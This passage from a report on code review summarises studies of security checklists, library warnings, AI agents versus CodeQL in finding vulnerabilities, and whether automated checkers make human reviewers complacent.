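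A checklist question can direct a reviewer to a line without showing what is wrong with it. One participant with a checklist missed the problem because they had judged MD5 to be "a good choice". Another looked up how strong it was. In the AES example, reviewers would probably answer a question such as "Is the encryption strong?" with a confident yes. Asking whether every call to `Cipher.getInstance` names a mode would supply the missing fact, but anyone who knows enough to write that question could write a rule for a static analyser instead.

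While preparing the experiment, the researchers also asked two security engineers to review the code, and each found both flaws before reading the checklist. Of the 117 participants who had the security instruction, 43 (37%) found both. This is a rare hint that specialists do better, but a very weak one, because two engineers who each had only a 37% chance of finding both flaws would still both succeed about 14% of the time.

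### Warnings built into a library

A warning can supply both the reminder and the missing knowledge. Gorski and colleagues modified PyCrypto to print a warning when a running program used an obsolete cipher, ECB mode or a weak hash function. The warning gave the file and line, explained the risk and offered secure code to replace the call. The 53 participants, nearly all professionals, wrote code to store a key and encrypt text, some with the modified library and some with the original.

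The warning appeared in 11 tasks, and participants then made 8 of them secure. With the original library, 22 tasks contained an error that would have triggered the warning, and participants corrected only one. Many people abandoned the study, especially in the group with the modified library, but only five of those who left had seen a warning. If those five count as failures, the warning still worked in 8 of 16 cases.

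A bigger limitation was that the message did not cover some kinds of insecure code, such as predictable initialisation vectors. Participants with the modified library produced insecure code in 22 tasks, including those where they later fixed it, but the message appeared in only half of these tasks.

These participants were writing code, and a reviewer who only reads a change would not see a message in the author's console. Their judgements of their own finished code are more relevant to review. On the encryption task, everyone who saw the warning correctly judged whether their code was secure. Where the warning would have applied but the library didn't have it, 66% of judgements were correct. A similar message beside the call in a pull request might help reviewers, although Gorski and colleagues did not test that. A coding agent that runs its own program could also read the message and fix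 the call before anyone reviews it.

### What automated checkers find

Instructions and checklists take up reviewers' time, whereas an automated checker can examine every change, including those that no person reads. Early AI reviewers were almost useless for finding security flaws. In early 2025, Amro and Alalfi submitted seven sets of deliberately vulnerable code to a preview version of GitHub's automatic reviewer (*GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, 2025). It left fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. On WebGoat, a training application full of well-known flaws, it reviewed 1,011 files and pointed out only one spelling mistake. A pull request that large is an unfair test, but the reviewer also missed an SQL injection in a nine-file test case, of which it reviewed four files.

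Coding agents have since become much better at this. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, collected 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types from C, C++ and Java projects. They asked several tools to find them, including Codex running GPT-5.4, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and CodeQL. They also ran the tools on 24 current projects and modules and estimated what share of the warnings were false. Combining their results across languages gives:

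| | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities found (of 265) | 165 (62%) | 192 (72%) | 37 (14%) |
| Command injections found (of 11) | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Warnings in current projects | 44 | 131 | about 6,900 |
| False warnings, among those checked | 20% | 79% | 85% |

Claude Code found more of the known vulnerabilities, but in the current projects only about 20% of its warnings were real problems, compared with about 80% of Codex's. Codex also did the initial classification of warnings as real or false, including its own, which could have favoured it. The researchers checked 621 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 94%.

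None of the eight types was cryptographic, so these results provide little evidence about flaws like the AES default. Command injection, the flaw in the `setDate` puzzle, is the closest to the earlier examples of API misuse. Both agents found a smaller share of the command injection flaws than of any of the other four types tested in Java. With only 11 cases, the exact rates are uncertain.

Missing knowledge of APIs limited the agents, much as it limits people. In one case, neither agent recognised that a function specific to the project allocated memory, so both missed a path on which the program never released it. The file had more than 17,000 lines. Li and colleagues then gave the tools a complete list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory and repeated the search for 50 memory leaks:

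| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% |

Specific facts about the API therefore helped the checkers a great deal, just as short descriptions of known misuse helped GPT-5.5 when it wrote Java. A team could try the same with cryptography, for example by telling an agent which calls need a fresh nonce. But the experiment covered only memory leaks, and real projects seldom have a complete list of such facts.

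### Why 70 of 89 and 0 of 90 are not detection rates

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports an even larger gap between AI and conventional checkers. Five models reviewed vulnerable programs they had written and flagged 70 of 89 (79%), while CodeQL flagged none of 90. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose the programs.

The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each answered 50 programming prompts in areas where security matters. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company Cobalt AI, searched the 250 results with their own tool, COBALT. It reported vulnerabilities in 162. For 90 of these, it also used a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations, to find an input that triggers the flaw. The CodeQL test used those 90 programs, and the self-review test used all but one, which a model did not finish reviewing.

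The prompts also covered passwords, cryptography and database queries, but 68 of the 90 programs were in C, and the flaw the researchers stress most is a miscalculated memory size:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

This line requests space for *n* four-byte integers. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around at 2³², so the program requests 4*n* mod 2³² bytes. If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, then 4*n* is 2³² + 4, and the program gets four bytes. It may then write more than a billion integers into space meant for one.

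CodeQL mostly looks for known unsafe patterns or follows untrusted input to a dangerous operation, and neither approach is well suited to this arithmetic. Its failure to find any of these flaws, which it isn't designed to find, doesn't show how well it would detect an injection or a weak cipher. It may even be correct not to flag some of them, because most current computers do this multiplication in 64 bits, where a positive 32-bit *n* is too small to make the result wrap around.

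The 79% is also hard to interpret, because all the programs were vulnerable and the researchers therefore could not count false alarms. One of the five models, Mistral Large, flagged all 17 of its programs, which could mean either that it detects flaws well or that it flags almost any program. The score also appears to count any program that the model called vulnerable, even if the model did not identify the flaw that COBALT had found.

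The result shows that models can often recognise problems in code they have just written. This makes a separate review step worthwhile, but a team would need to test it on code without such problems before relying on it.

### When people review with a checker

A good checker doesn't necessarily make its users better reviewers. They may search less carefully where it reports nothing, though the lack of a warning is weak evidence that code is safe. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a survey in which Microsoft developers said they would accept some missed flaws in return for far fewer false alarms. A checker designed to meet that preference will miss some real flaws.

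The closest experiment on this is by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted problems such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors in small Java and Python programs. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. A third of the reviews started without an existing review, a third started from a review by ChatGPT, and a third started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as automated.

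ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. They reported more minor issues, but they saved no time and were no more confident.

If the developers had searched as well as they did alone, and if ChatGPT's findings had been independent of theirs, the combination should have found about 1 − (1 − 0.42)(1 − 0.50) = 71%. The shortfall suggests that they searched less, but ChatGPT may also have found the easy problems that people would have noticed anyway. The developers' comments are better evidence, because those who started from ChatGPT's reviews mostly commented on places already mentioned in those reviews. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working alone.

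The experiment was small, however. Reviewers had almost exactly the same estimated odds of finding a given problem with ChatGPT's review as without it, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.5 to 2, so the review could have halved or doubled those odds. GPT-4 was also a much weaker checker than current agents. Developers who received the complete list usually kept every item, so a better checker would probably raise the number of problems reported.

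None of the planted problems concerned security. No published experiment appears to have measured whether people catch more API misuse when they review with an automated checker. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the 2024 experiment as the controlled evidence on AI-assisted review in general. It also describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers in that study acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

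Irrelevant warnings can mislead reviewers as well as waste their time. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) cites research on C and C++ projects in which many warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. A reviewer who investigates such a warning and finds it harmless may wrongly conclude that the whole function is safe. Using an AI reviewer instead wouldn't necessarily avoid this problem. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that AI reviewers accepted an analyser's false assurances more readily than its false alarms.

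Whether complacency outweighs the benefit depends on how good the checker is. If the checker catches a share *c* of the misuse, people review a share *r* of the changes, and reviewers catch a share *d* of what the checker missed in those changes, then

share missed = (1 − *c*)(1 − *rd*).

The table applies this to 100 cases of misuse, using the same review share (68%) and detection rates (65% and 21%) as the earlier example of missed misuse. The checkers catch 62% or 14%, the same rates as Codex and CodeQL on the known vulnerabilities. These rates come from different kinds of flaw, so the results are only illustrative.

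| | Well-known flaw missed | Obscure flaw missed |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 56 | 86 |
| Strong checker, reviewers as careful as before | 21 | 33 |
| Strong checker, reviewers find nothing more | 38 | 38 |
| Weak checker, reviewers find nothing more | 86 | 86 |

A strong checker helps even if reviewers stop looking for flaws altogether, but a weak one can do serious harm if they assume that code it doesn't flag is safe. That harm is limited to flaws they would otherwise have caught.

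Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. This should keep the checker from narrowing the reviewer's search, and the checker could still supply knowledge the reviewer lacks. They did not test the idea, and it would not help reviewers handle a large volume of code, because a person would still have to review each change in full.
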